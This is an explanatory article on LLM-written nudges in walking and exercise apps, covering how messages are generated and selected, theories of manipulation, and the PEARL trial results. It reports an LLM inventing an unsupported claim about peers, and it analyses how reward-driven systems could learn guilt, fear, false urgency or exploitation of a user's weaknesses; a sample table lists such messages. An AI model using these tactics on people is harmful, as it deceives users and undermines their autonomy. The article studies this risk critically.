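# Repeated, personalised messages written by language models in behaviour-change apps: their effects and the risk of manipulation

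## How behaviour-change apps write and send messages

Behaviour-change apps are phone programs that help people walk more, sleep better, eat differently or keep up treatment for an illness. They do much of this through system-initiated messages, which the app decides to send rather than sending in reply to the user. For years, people wrote these messages in advance and software picked one from a list. From 2023 on, researchers and then companies began using large language models (LLMs) to write them. These models are trained on text and write new text in response to instructions and context. An LLM can write a different message for each user each day. It can also personalise messages, which here means fitting their content, tone or timing to data about the user.

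Many of these apps are just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs), systems that use data about a person's current situation to decide whether, when and how to send support. *The Last JITAI?* (Haag, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard scheme, which comes from earlier work by Nahum-Shani and colleagues. At each decision point, such as noon every day, the system reads a few tailoring variables, such as the weather or recent steps. A decision rule uses these values to select an intervention option, which may be to send nothing. Designers intend each message to improve a proximal outcome, such as the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes, and hope that many small gains will add up to a distal outcome, such as a more active life. The usual intervention is a nudge, a prompt meant to steer a person's choice without removing options or changing costs much.

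Take an invented walking app that sends one LLM-written message a day for 60 days. One of its users, Ines, is 47, works at a desk and averages 5,200 steps a day. At sign-up she fills in a short personality questionnaire and lets the app read her step count and rough location. Each evening she rates her mood from 1 to 5 and can add a line of free text. Three of her messages read as follows:

- Day 4: "Dry until six today. Fifteen minutes on foot after lunch could give you some energy for that long meeting."
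- Day 23: "You walked on four of the last seven days, always before nine. What made those mornings work?"
- Day 41: "Most people who joined when you did are still meeting their goal. One short loop tonight and you're back with them."

### One message, step by step

The first step is to collect data about the user, some of which goes out of date much faster than the rest. In the PEARL trial, described in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers sent Fitbit users one notification a day for 60 days. They collected age, gender, education and answers to a 20-question survey about barriers to exercise once, at the start. The software recalculated other inputs from the last seven days: average steps, whether steps were rising or falling, the share of missing data, and the user's feedback on earlier notifications.

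Other systems ask the user directly. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study with 54 active participants, most of them young people at a university. Every day the participants rated their mood, their stress, their confidence that they would be active, and how likely they were to join others in exercise. They also marked whether they were more concerned with gaining something or with avoiding a loss, and wrote a few lines about their day. The researchers withheld the mood and stress scores from the message system, saving them for later analysis. But they also prompted the LLM to identify the user's mood from the written lines, so information about mood could still reach the system. Free text contains more detail than rating scales and is more sensitive. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer,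 Song and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same study, reports interviews with nine participants, who described writing about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative.

Message generators can also use personality data, which changes more slowly than other inputs. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), 90 people described five moments from their past week on 20 features, including location, body position, mood, weather and company. Some versions of the message generator also received each person's scores on the Big Five personality traits, a standard set that includes openness and agreeableness.

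The app then decides whether to send anything. HeartSteps, a long-running research app for walking, does this by weighted chance. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes an algorithm that sets the probability of a suggestion at each decision point from the time of day, recent activity, the weather and what earlier responses indicate about receptive moments. In the personality study, the LLM made the decision and chose to send a message in 2,345 of 3,600 cases, about 65%. It had no record of earlier messages when making each decision. That did no harm in a study of remembered situations, but in a live app the same design could approve a message at every decision point of a busy day, because its input would not include the messages already sent.

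Many systems skip this step and always send a message. PEARL always sent one nudge, and its algorithm chose only between 6 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon. Jörke, Chung and colleagues built the research app Bloom at Stanford (*Bloom*, 2026). It sends LLM-written notifications every morning, every evening and 15 minutes after each planned activity. The walking app sends a message every day, so only the hour can change.

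The system then needs a behaviour change technique, a named active ingredient for the message. The standard catalogue lists 93 of them. Song and colleagues used four:

- Self-monitoring asks people to look at their own record, as on Ines's day 23.
- Gain framing names the benefits of acting, as on day 4.
- Loss framing names the costs of not acting. The study's template warned of weight gain, poor sleep and heart problems.
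- Social comparison points to what others do, as on day 41.

They used only four types of message because an algorithm that learns from ratings needs more data the more options it has to try. PEARL instead sorted its messages by the barrier each addressed: ability, planning, physical opportunity, social opportunity, perceived benefit and prioritisation.

The LLM then writes the message, following a prompt that is longer than anything the user will see. In Song and colleagues' study, the prompt assigns the model a role, explains each input, and defines the four techniques with an example of each. The message must refer to the user's current situation and match the length and style of the user's own writing. It must not contain impolite language or assumptions that the data do not support. The model must return three fields: the technique, an account of its reasoning, and the message. The account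 helps with debugging, but the same model generates it, and even a plausible account may not describe how the model made its choice.

In one message that Song and colleagues print, the model used a participant's own worry to encourage activity. The participant had evidently written about trouble at school, and the loss-framed reply warned that "missing out on even a short walk today could add to stress". Another message, built on social comparison, told a student in the exam period that many peers were also finding creative ways to stay active. The prompt's list of inputs contains no figures on other participants, so the model had no basis for that claim. The fixed template for the same technique made a similar claim, but a person had written it once and anyone could check it, whereas an LLM writes a new version for each recipient.

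Delivery limits how long messages can be and how much attention they get. Haag and colleagues allowed 75 characters for the notification and 100 to 300 for the longer text inside the app. In *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, a survey of notification systems in consumer apps, Agrawal (2026) roughly estimates that users take under two seconds to open, dismiss or ignore a notification. PEARL's nudges were text only and easy to dismiss, and they stayed on the study's page in the Fitbit app for the rest of the day.

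Last, the app logs what happened: whether the user opened the message, how they rated it, how far they walked. One of these numbers may become the reward, the number a learning system is set to increase. Song and colleagues used a rating from 1 to 5. PEARL used steps in the 24 hours after the nudge, measured against the same person's earlier habits:

reward = (steps after the nudge − usual steps) / usual steps

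The usual step count depended on the time of the nudge and whether it was a weekday. If Ines normally walks 5,000 steps in such a period and now walks 5,500, the reward is 0.1. PEARL also collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of each nudge. Its software ran every midnight and had each user's decision for the day ready by 5 a.m. The researchers retrained the model weekly on pooled data from everyone in that arm of the trial, so each person's walking affected the nudges that others received.

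### Four ways of producing the text

Song and colleagues compared the main methods in a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each person many times. Every day, the software randomly assigned each participant one of five methods. Four were the basic designs, and the fifth was the LLM design with a message history added.

| Method | What picks the technique | Where the words come from | What carries over to the next day |
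|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | A random draw or a fixed rule | People, in advance | Nothing |
| Templates chosen by a contextual bandit | The bandit | People, in advance | Estimates of how well each technique does, pooled across users |
| LLM alone | The LLM | The LLM | Nothing, unless the prompt includes past messages |
| Bandit and LLM | The bandit | The LLM, within the chosen technique | The bandit's estimates; nothing on the LLM's side |

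Fixed templates are cheap, and a psychologist can approve every word before launch. But with one template for each of four techniques, a user would read each sentence about 15 times in 60 days, and their response may weaken as similar messages are repeated, an effect called habituation. A larger library reduces this repetition. PEARL had about 155 messages. Experts wrote roughly 20 for each theme, and LLMs supplied another 5 to 10, which experts then checked. PEARL is therefore mainly a test of how to choose among human-written nudges. PEARL and the walking app both use daily messages over 60 days, but the text of their messages differs.

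A contextual bandit is an algorithm that uses the user's current data to pick one of several actions, observes a reward and updates its later picks. It has to balance sending what has worked so far against trying options on which it has little data. Song and colleagues used Thompson sampling, in which the algorithm keeps a range of plausible average ratings for each technique. Suppose that after two weeks gain framing stands at 3.7, give or take 0.2, while social comparison, which the app has rarely sent, stands at 3.3, give or take 0.6. Each day the algorithm draws one value at random from each range and sends the technique with the highest draw. If the draws are 3.6 for gain framing and 3.9 for social comparison, Ines gets social comparison, and her rating narrows its range. The algorithm therefore keeps trying techniques with wide ranges until it has enough data to compare them reliably.

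The word "contextual" can promise more than a given bandit delivers. In Song and colleagues' model the expected rating of technique *a* on day *t* is

μ(a, t) = Xₜ·β + γₐ

where Xₜ holds the day's three psychological scores, β holds weights that all techniques share, and γₐ is the technique's own effect. On any one day the first term is the same for all four techniques, so it cancels when the algorithm compares them. As printed, the formula uses context to sharpen the estimate of each technique's average rating. It cannot favour self-monitoring on a day of low confidence and social comparison on a day of high confidence. For that, a bandit needs terms that combine context with technique, or a separate model for each action. Lee and colleagues took the second course, with one reward model for each of their 12 combinations of theme and time. They also explored more simply: with a set probability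 the system dropped its best guess and picked at random. They set the parameter at 0.7 or 0.8, though their description contradicts itself on whether a higher value means more random picks or fewer.

An LLM working alone both chooses the technique and writes the message. In the study by Hofer and colleagues, the LLM varied its wording far more than its technique. Gain framing made up 60–70% of the choices in the two conditions where the LLM chose the technique, whereas the bandit algorithms spread their choices more evenly. Some interviewees valued this variety because it showed them techniques they would not have picked themselves.

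In its basic form this design is stateless, so the model writes each day's message with no record of the previous ones. The history variant adds past messages to the prompt, with instructions to avoid near-repeats and build on earlier suggestions. It is unclear how much history the model received. Song and colleagues describe the last ten interactions, including ratings, while Hofer and colleagues give about five or six messages. The prompt printed in both papers allows up to five earlier messages and lists no ratings. This matters to anyone copying the design, because ratings let the model adapt to what the user liked. Without them, it can do little more than avoid repeating its old messages.

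In the hybrid, the bandit chooses the technique and the LLM writes the message, with a prompt that forbids it to switch techniques. This gives the designers an explicit rule and a numerical record for the choice of technique. The prompt is also shorter, since the model no longer has to weigh four options. The LLM's choice of what to say remains opaque. The record shows that Ines received social comparison on day 41 because that technique had the highest draw, but not why the message told her that most people were still meeting their goal. Hofer and colleagues point out that nobody has yet combined a bandit with an LLM that also receives the user's history. The walking app does this by including the last ten messages in the prompt.

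After each conversation with Bloom's coach, an LLM writes a dated summary that serves as memory. The app uses these summaries and activity data to personalise later messages. For example, if a user mentions a bad knee in the first week, that can affect a notification in the fourth.

### How this differs from a chatbot

Most research on LLMs and exercise concerns chatbots. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of LLM-based conversational agents, which mostly act as coaches or recommend activities. These agents can use the same underlying model as an app that sends messages, but the reader's situation is different.

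Someone who opens a chatbot has chosen the moment and usually has a question in mind. When the app decides when to send a message, the user may be in a meeting or putting a child to bed, and may not be thinking about exercise. Unless the app also offers a chat, she can't ask what the claim is based on, and 75 characters leave no room for a reason or a caveat. For example, "Skipping your walk raises your risk" fits on a lock screen, but there is no room to add how much the risk rises or for whom.

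The series is also long, so a slight slant, say towards guilt, can return every day for two months. Each of Ines's 60 messages is trivial by itself, and a reviewer who read only one would probably approve it. A system that learns from her responses can also strengthen whichever slant gets results. Ines influences the messages mainly through data that she may not know she is supplying, whereas a user in a conversation partly steers it through her questions.

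Song and colleagues' study falls between the two cases. At an hour participants had chosen, a notification asked them to answer questions and write about their day. The app showed them a single tailored message only after they had done so. The people Hofer and colleagues interviewed compared it to keeping a journal that answers back, and two of them wanted to ask follow-up questions, which the app did not allow. The ratings therefore come from people who had just spent several minutes thinking about their day and their exercise. People may respond differently to a message that appears on their lock screen without that reflection beforehand, as PEARL's did.

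### From a test of GPT-4 to commercial products

The idea that an LLM could run a JITAI is recent. Haag and colleagues tested it in June 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and published the results in 2025 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They argued that the hand-written rules in existing systems become unmanageable as variables are added. Learning algorithms, they said, need a lot of data before they work well, and badly placed messages may drive the user away before then.

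The researchers invented three patients in cardiac rehabilitation and put each in five situations. For every situation, ten separate GPT-4 sessions, ten health professionals and ten laypeople decided whether to send a message and, if so, wrote it, which gave 450 responses. Other professionals and laypeople then rated these on seven-point scales. GPT-4's responses averaged 5.46 for appropriateness, against 4.59 for the professionals and 4.58 for the laypeople, and the gap was wider for how engaging they seemed (6.01 against 4.67 and 4.59). Because the patients were fictional, the study could not measure whether the messages changed behaviour or how people would respond to repeated ones. It showed that GPT-4 could write a single notification that raters preferred to a professional's, and it prompted several of the studies above.

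Commercial products now do this kind of work. According to a Boston Consulting Group report cited in EMARKETER's *Google injects Gemini AI coach into revamped health app* (2026), the AI tools people use most for their own health, apart from general chatbots, are wearables with AI features, nutrition and fitness coaching apps, and tools that explain test results. Agrawal also describes LLM-written notifications in social media and online shopping, although most commercial notification systems still fill blanks in templates.

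Google's Health Coach, built on the company's Gemini models, is the most prominent example in health. It left public preview on 20 May 2026, after more than 500,000 users had given feedback, according to Google (2026), and is included in a subscription that costs $9.99 a month. Google says new users begin with a conversation about their goals, routine, equipment and injuries, and a "Today" tab then shows them insights they did not ask for. The coach can draw on watch data, weight from a smart scale and glucose readings (Google, *A new, personal health coach is coming to Fitbit*). It saves what users tell it as "Coach Notes" and uses them in later guidance (Google, *Personal health coach built with Gemini*). Google says the same subscription includes features that track shifts in a person's health in the background and send notifications about them.

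## Telling manipulation from acceptable persuasion

Persuasion is any communication intended to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, so nearly every message from an app that encourages walking is persuasion. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting their biases. People who accept that definition still disagree about whether guilt trips, frightening facts and tailored wording are manipulative, and anyone who approves or rejects messages needs to know why.

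### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. It compares two groups of friends. One group shows off fine martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. She is tempted, but she knows what they are doing and can take it into account, so the decision is still hers. The other group knows that she worries about her weight, and posts articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink and agrees that this is the better choice, but these friends have still manipulated her, because she doesn't know that they planned it.

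An influence can be open even if nobody explains how it works. Susser and colleagues discuss the graphic warnings on cigarette packs, where smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there and what effect health officials hope for. The influence would be hidden if these ordinary assumptions were wrong, for instance if the alcohol lobby had paid for the pictures to steer smokers towards drink. On this account, an influence must be hidden to count as manipulation. Manipulators usually also exploit a weakness in how people decide, and the effect is worse when they target a weakness specific to one person, but neither is required.

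In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by the state of mind that the influencer intends to produce. He argues that to manipulate someone is to try to move her away from certain ideals: her beliefs should be true and relevant, her desires should fit what she thinks she has reason to do, and her emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. In one of his examples, Jill is afraid of losing her job. Her partner Jack brings up the layoffs while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. This is manipulation even if Jill sees exactly what he is doing. By contrast, someone who describes a famine vividly so that the listener gives it the weight it deserves is not manipulating, even though the description relies heavily on emotion.

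El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote a definition specifically for AI output. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
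- It is likely to subvert or degrade people's autonomy in making decisions, or the quality or integrity of how they decide.

Rational persuasion has the same aim but relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The definition does not require the influence to be hidden or intended to mislead, so it is easier to apply to a language model. El-Sayed and colleagues also rank persuasive mechanisms by risk, though they call the ranking inexact. They place deception and strategies such as inducing guilt or fear and applying social pressure at the top, framing in the middle and personalisation at the bottom.

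The accounts differ most over open pressure. Susser and colleagues deny that an obvious guilt trip is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly use the word for guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, all of which are hard to miss. Noggle's account, which he discusses most recently in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), covers both trickery and pressure as ways of leading someone into a mistake. Trickery gives the target a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets her to act against her own better judgement.

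Coercion, deception and nudging are related to manipulation but not the same as it. Coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative, and the person usually knows it. An employer who fired staff for missing a step goal would be coercing them, but an app that only sends text rarely has that power. Deception causes false beliefs, and El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. A nudge leaves every option open but can still be manipulative. For Susser and colleagues, a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. A nutrition label does not meet these conditions. Ines's day-4 message about the dry weather is similar to the label because it gives her a relevant fact for an obvious purpose.

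### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by the way a person is influenced, from outcome harm, the damage that results from what that person then believes or does.

Manipulation and harm can each occur without the other. Suppose Ines's day-41 message, which said that most people who joined when she did are still meeting their goal, was false but got her out for a walk. The walk was good for her health, but she based her decision to take it on an invented fact. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which an AI system uses sound reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily and that person goes on to develop an eating disorder. The harm is serious even though the system did not bypass the person's reasoning.

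In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a later DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measure process harm and outcome harm separately in experiments. They hold that manipulation always causes process harm, whereas outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change is bad for the person. On that view, a manipulative message that Ines ignores still counts against the app. Susser and colleagues use the word more strictly, and would say Ines was manipulated only if the attempt affected her decision. Since that is often impossible to establish, they propose judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The two views lead to much the same decisions for someone reviewing messages before they go out.

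The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes that manipulation damages autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she argues that manipulators leave the choice with their target, and that much human interaction, including courtship, depends on manipulation that is often harmless. One reply is that false beliefs make it harder for people to reach the goals they have chosen. This reply is strong for a health app. Ines is trying to work out what she can keep up, and made-up facts about how other people manage will mislead her.

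A team has to look separately for dishonesty in the messages and for physical harm caused by them, such as someone walking on an injured knee. Steps can rise even if the messages were dishonest, and the team can't tell from reading the messages how people acted on them.

### A test for single messages

Anne Barnhill, another philosopher whom the encyclopedia discusses, suggests that applied ethics can often do without an agreed definition. It is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether that feature is a problem. For messages from an app, these questions cover most of what the three accounts disagree about:

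1. Is everything the message states or implies true, and does the app hold data to support it?
2. Do the facts and feelings it brings up get the weight they deserve in today's decision?
3. Could the user roughly guess why she got this message in this wording, and would it still work if the company told her?
4. Does it make refusing unpleasant, for example through guilt or repeated reminders?

The team has enough grounds to reject a message if it contains a claim they know is false or have never checked, or if the company could not safely disclose its reason for sending it. How much weight a message gives to a point and how much pressure it puts on the user are matters of degree, so the team has to use judgement.

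The table applies the three accounts to five invented messages.

| Message | Hidden influence? | Faulty state of mind? | Manipulative under DeepMind's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Years of inactivity raise the risk of heart disease. A walk today helps you build the habit." (True) | No | No, if the worry fits the risk | Probably not: loss framing, but with a relevant fact |
| "Many others in your group are meeting their goals." (Nobody has checked) | Yes | Yes, a belief without a basis | Yes |
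| "Last chance! Walk by six or lose this week's progress." (Nothing will be lost) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "You promised yourself a walk yesterday and let yourself down." | No | Yes, if the guilt exceeds the lapse | Yes |
| "One bad day is how people slip back." (Worded for a high neuroticism score) | Yes | Yes, if it causes more worry than the facts warrant | Yes |

The true warning is the easiest to defend, but not only because it is true. It is framed as a loss, and people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. El-Sayed and colleagues list such framing among the means a model can use to manipulate. Defenders of nudging answer that every message needs some frame. A surgeon, for example, has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients choose it more often when they hear "90% survival" than "10% fatality". The encyclopedia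 compares this defence to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Choosing a loss frame therefore needs its own justification, and the warning has one because inactivity does raise the risk of heart disease.

Such warnings more often go wrong by exaggerating the harm. The loss-framed template in Song and colleagues' study warns of heart problems, which is reasonable as a statement about years of inactivity but exaggerated as a reason to go out tonight, since one missed walk hardly matters. Their LLM's reply to a participant who had trouble at school, which warned that skipping a walk could add to stress, is harder to judge. Unlike the layoffs in Noggle's example, stress is relevant to the decision, since exercise can relieve it. But the reply gave a worried person one more thing to worry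 about. "A short walk might take the edge off" would have made the same point without adding to the worry.

An unchecked claim about other people in the group still misleads if it happens to be true, because users reasonably assume that an app with everyone's step counts has looked at them. A checked figure can mislead too. If the app counts only people who still open it, "most are meeting their goal" leaves out everyone who gave up. The state of Minnesota truthfully told residents that 90% of them pay their taxes, but Susser and colleagues consider the practice plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state presented the figure, because its purpose may have been hidden. The purpose of such a message is plain in a walking app, so "212 of the 340 people who started in March met their goal this week" is acceptable if the numbers are right.

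Invented urgency is unacceptable on all three accounts, and Agrawal names false scarcity and synthetic urgency as points where LLM-written notifications cross into manipulation. The deadline in Ines's day-4 message wasn't invented, since it came from the weather forecast. Targets that are real but arbitrary are harder to judge. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them "you're $10 away from making $330!" Susser and colleagues see such messages as attempts to exploit people's preoccupation with goals. "Only 240 steps to 6,000" works the same way. If Ines chose 6,000 herself, the message reminds her of her own aim. If the software always picks the next round number, she will get a new target as soon as she reaches this one.

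The message about yesterday's missed walk is an open guilt trip. Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation, because it hides nothing. On their view, someone who gives in to it has acted on a bad reason, unless the pressure was impossible to resist, which would make it coercion. El-Sayed and colleagues class guilt as a manipulative strategy and cite evidence that it increases compliance, which is also why a system rewarded for steps might come to use it. Asking whether the message gives the missed walk too much weight is more useful here than settling whether to call it manipulation. Guilt is appropriate when a person has wronged someone, but Ines has only missed a walk, so mild regret is about right. "Yesterday's walk didn't happen. Same time today?" mentions the missed walk without trying to make her feel guilty.

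Neuroticism, one of the Big Five personality traits, is a tendency towards worry and distress. El-Sayed and colleagues describe almost exactly the case in the table, in which a model identifies highly neurotic people and sends them frightening messages so that they act out of anxiety. They don't object to all tailoring, and they count giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break as rational persuasion. So whether tailoring is acceptable depends on how the adjusted tone influences the user. A company could tell Ines that it keeps her messages calm because her answers suggest that she worries easily. It could hardly expect the messages to keep working if it told her that it mentions setbacks for the same reason. The company should disclose even the calm tailoring, because nobody filling in a personality questionnaire in a walking app would assume that it sets the tone of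 her notifications. One sentence beside the questionnaire would tell her. Whether such matching affects behaviour is a separate question.

### Whether 60 acceptable messages can add up to manipulation

A series can have properties that none of its parts has. One request for a new phone is not nagging, but the fortieth is. Similarly, El-Sayed and colleagues list the exaggeration of minor dangers through repetition as a technique of fearmongering. Anyone who read the whole series would notice either of these. It is harder to judge a series in which every message looks fine and the trouble lies in how the system selects them. The argument that such a series can be manipulative goes as follows:

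1. Each of Ines's 60 messages is true, proportionate and open about its purpose.
2. The system chooses messages partly from the record of what she responded to before.
3. She may respond because a message gives her a good reason or because it touches a weakness, and the system's data do not distinguish the two. Wherever touching a weakness gets more response, the system will do it more often.
4. Ines sees the messages but not the selection, and could not easily work it out.
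5. Hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses is manipulation.
6. Therefore the series can manipulate her although no single message does.

The premise that the app learns from Ines's record holds only for some designs. An app that uses fixed templates doesn't learn from it. Song and colleagues' bandit algorithm pooled ratings across users, so it could find a weakness that the group shared but not one peculiar to Ines. An LLM that reads her history and ratings could find a weakness peculiar to her.

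The argument depends mainly on the empirical claim that selection will favour messages that exploit users' weaknesses. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps those that increase a target behaviour. According to the encyclopedia, this algorithm would plausibly end up with influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. For some users, though, good reasons may work best.

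Suppose that Ines walks most reliably after being told that her step count has dipped. By day 60 she has received 35 such messages, all accurate, but none has mentioned that her daily average has risen from 5,200 to 6,100 steps. She now falsely believes that she is failing, though no message stated this. This version of the argument does not require the influence to be hidden. By Noggle's standard, the series has drawn her attention to the wrong facts and left her with a faulty belief.

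Good coaches also adapt to their clients over time, which is a good reason to think adaptation isn't wrong in itself. A coach notices that one client likes figures and another likes jokes, drops whatever doesn't work and rarely explains any of it, and nobody calls that manipulation. Clients expect a coach to learn, and Ines probably expects the same of an app that advertises personalisation, so the fact that it adapts isn't hidden from her.

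But coaches can manipulate too. El-Sayed and colleagues describe one who cites proven health benefits while also shaming the client about their body. A decent coach will refuse to use shame even if it works, but a bandit algorithm will keep sending shaming messages that work unless someone builds in a limit, because its only feedback is the number of steps the user takes afterwards. The comparison with coaching is therefore a good defence of the app only if someone has decided which kinds of response it may not exploit.

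Perhaps nobody at the company meant Ines to feel like a failure, either. Susser and colleagues, like Noggle in 1996, hold that manipulation requires intent, so on their accounts the series of messages might not qualify. The encyclopedia describes several ways to deal with this, including dropping the requirement of intent and accepting that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Another, close to the philosopher Michael Klenk's view, is to define manipulation as influence exerted without care for whether it shows people real reasons. This definition suits a working team best because it focuses on something the team controls. People who set a system to learn from responses, and never read what it has learned to send, can foresee a result like Ines's without wanting it.

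A reviewer can apply the same test to a whole series by reading one user's 60 messages in order and asking what the user would now believe about herself, her risks and other people, and whether those beliefs are true. The reviewer can also check which kinds of message became more common over the series, and whether the company would be willing to tell her why.

### What the user agreed to

Developers can argue that pushing Ines towards her goal carries out her choice rather than overriding it, because she chose the goal, installed the app and allowed notifications. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly submit to persuasion in coaching and weight management.

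There is a serious case for such nudging, because people often fail to do what they themselves think best and may want help on the days when that happens. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. If a friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning, he seems to support her autonomy more than he undermines it. Most nudges are less drastic. Susser and colleagues judge that most of those recommended by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, are transparent and correct people's weaknesses instead of exploiting them. A reminder at the hour when Ines usually gives up would be a nudge of this kind.

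Critics reply that sharing someone's goal does not settle how one may pursue it. The friends who posted the calorie articles shared the drinker's aim, but she would still feel manipulated if she found out. Massimo Renzo, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argues that a person who manipulates you towards your own goal does care about your happiness, but does not treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue that goal. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) also objects on welfare grounds that manipulators replace a person's choices about their own life with those of outsiders, who probably know less about it. Ines, for example, may be skipping her walk because her knee hurts or her father is ill. More data would reduce the app's ignorance but not remove it. Even Tonya's friend would have done better to find an honest way of helping, and an app almost always has one because it can generate another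 wording in seconds.

Still, Ines gave some permission, whereas Tonya's friend and the people who put up the calorie posters didn't ask for any. She agreed to regular prompts towards a walking goal, based on data that she knew the app collected. She could agree to more, for example by switching on a "strict coach" mode. A user who does that has asked for pressure, including blunt messages.

Ines hasn't agreed to be told false claims by installing the app, because she relies on its information to decide when and how far to walk. She also hasn't agreed to uses of her data that she had no reason to expect, or to aims that she doesn't share. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), a study of chatbot conversations, associates manipulation with covertly pursuing an objective that the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect. A company that sells subscriptions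 wants Ines to keep using the app, while Ines wants to walk more. These aims mostly coincide until walking has become a habit and she no longer needs reminders. A message suggesting that she would slip back without the app would then serve the company's aim while appearing to serve hers.

Consent can also go out of date. When Ines agreed to receive messages, the system held little information about her. By day 41 it may hold weeks of mood ratings and several notes about a death in the family. In Shen and colleagues' taxonomy, the user's vulnerability, the difficulty of reversing the action and an imbalance of power can each make an otherwise acceptable nudge impermissible. Consent she gave when she was well may not cover a week of illness or grief. It may also have been invalid from the start if the sign-up screens manipulated her into giving it, since medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation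 undermines consent.

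## Measuring whether the messages change behaviour

To find out whether an app's messages make people walk more, researchers have to measure how much people walk and estimate how much they would have walked without the messages. Studies of LLMs and exercise seldom do both. Only three of the 13 studies in Silacci and colleagues' review of chatbots collected objective data on physical activity. The largest trial of daily nudges did measure steps, but people wrote most of its messages.

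### PEARL: choosing nudges from a library

Between February and June 2024, Lee and colleagues enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States, aged 22 to 60, who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day. They paid nobody to take part. Software assigned each person at random to one of four groups for 60 days. The control group received none of the study's nudges but kept Fitbit's ordinary notifications, which include reminders to be active. The other three groups received one nudge a day from the same library and differed only in how the software chose the theme and the hour:

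- In the random group, it drew both by lot.
- In the fixed group, it followed the survey that participants had filled in at the start. People who scored low on planning, for example, got more nudges about planning. These odds stayed the same throughout.
- In the learning group, a contextual bandit made the choice and kept adjusting to how much people walked after each nudge.

The main outcome was the change in average daily steps from the month before the study to its second month. The table shows the differences between the groups in steps a day. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, which are roughly the range of values that are plausible given the data.

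| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 | Plausible range, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nudges vs no nudges | +78 | +63 | −100 to +230 |
| Fixed nudges vs no nudges | +58 | +75 | −85 to +235 |
| Learning system vs no nudges | +296 | +210 | +45 to +375 |
| Learning system vs random nudges | +218 | +147 | −15 to +310 |
| Learning system vs fixed nudges | +238 | +135 | −25 to +295 |

At one month the learning group was clearly ahead of all the others. At two months it was still 210 steps ahead of the control group, but its lead over the groups that received random or fixed nudges had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

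The 210-step result is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee and colleagues had named four comparisons as the main test: random nudges against none, fixed against random, and the learning system against both fixed and random. None of the four was significant at two months. The 210-step result comes from a secondary comparison, between the learning system and no nudges, and they advise caution with the secondary results. They also registered the trial with ClinicalTrials.gov only retrospectively. The learning system learned from everyone in its group, so participants' results were not independent. Lee and colleagues say this may have made the group's result look more certain than it was in their model of steps over time.

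People in the random group got a sensible, expert-approved message every day and walked perhaps 63 steps more than people who got none, though the true figure could be zero or as high as 230. On this evidence, sending a decent message every day does not reliably raise activity.

The control group received no study nudges, but its average still rose from 5,660 steps to 6,050 in the first month. Spring weather may have helped, as may having just volunteered for an exercise study. The learning group's average rose by 676 steps in the same month. Without a control group, an app company would have credited the nudges with all 676 steps, even though the control group gained 390, more than half as many, without them.

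The analysis covers only 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled (the paper gives 68%, which does not match its own numbers). To be included, a person had to record at least 500 steps on at least seven days of the baseline month and of each study month. About 55% of the control group met this requirement, compared with 59% of the learning group, so the analysed groups differ slightly from the randomised ones. Lee and colleagues found that the data were not missing purely at random. Of the people analysed, 86% were women, and all already owned a Fitbit.

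The learning system changed the content and timing of nudges only modestly. Compared with the random group, its users received 10% more nudges about ability and 7% more in the afternoon slot. The system first favoured nudges about benefits and planning, then moved towards ability after about a week. Earlier step patterns, weight and age influenced its predictions most.

The importance of 210 steps is also debatable. For one person, they amount to about two minutes of walking. Lee and colleagues call the gain modest but argue that 200 to 300 extra steps a day, if sustained, could improve health across a large population. However, the trial lasted only two months, and the gain was already shrinking.

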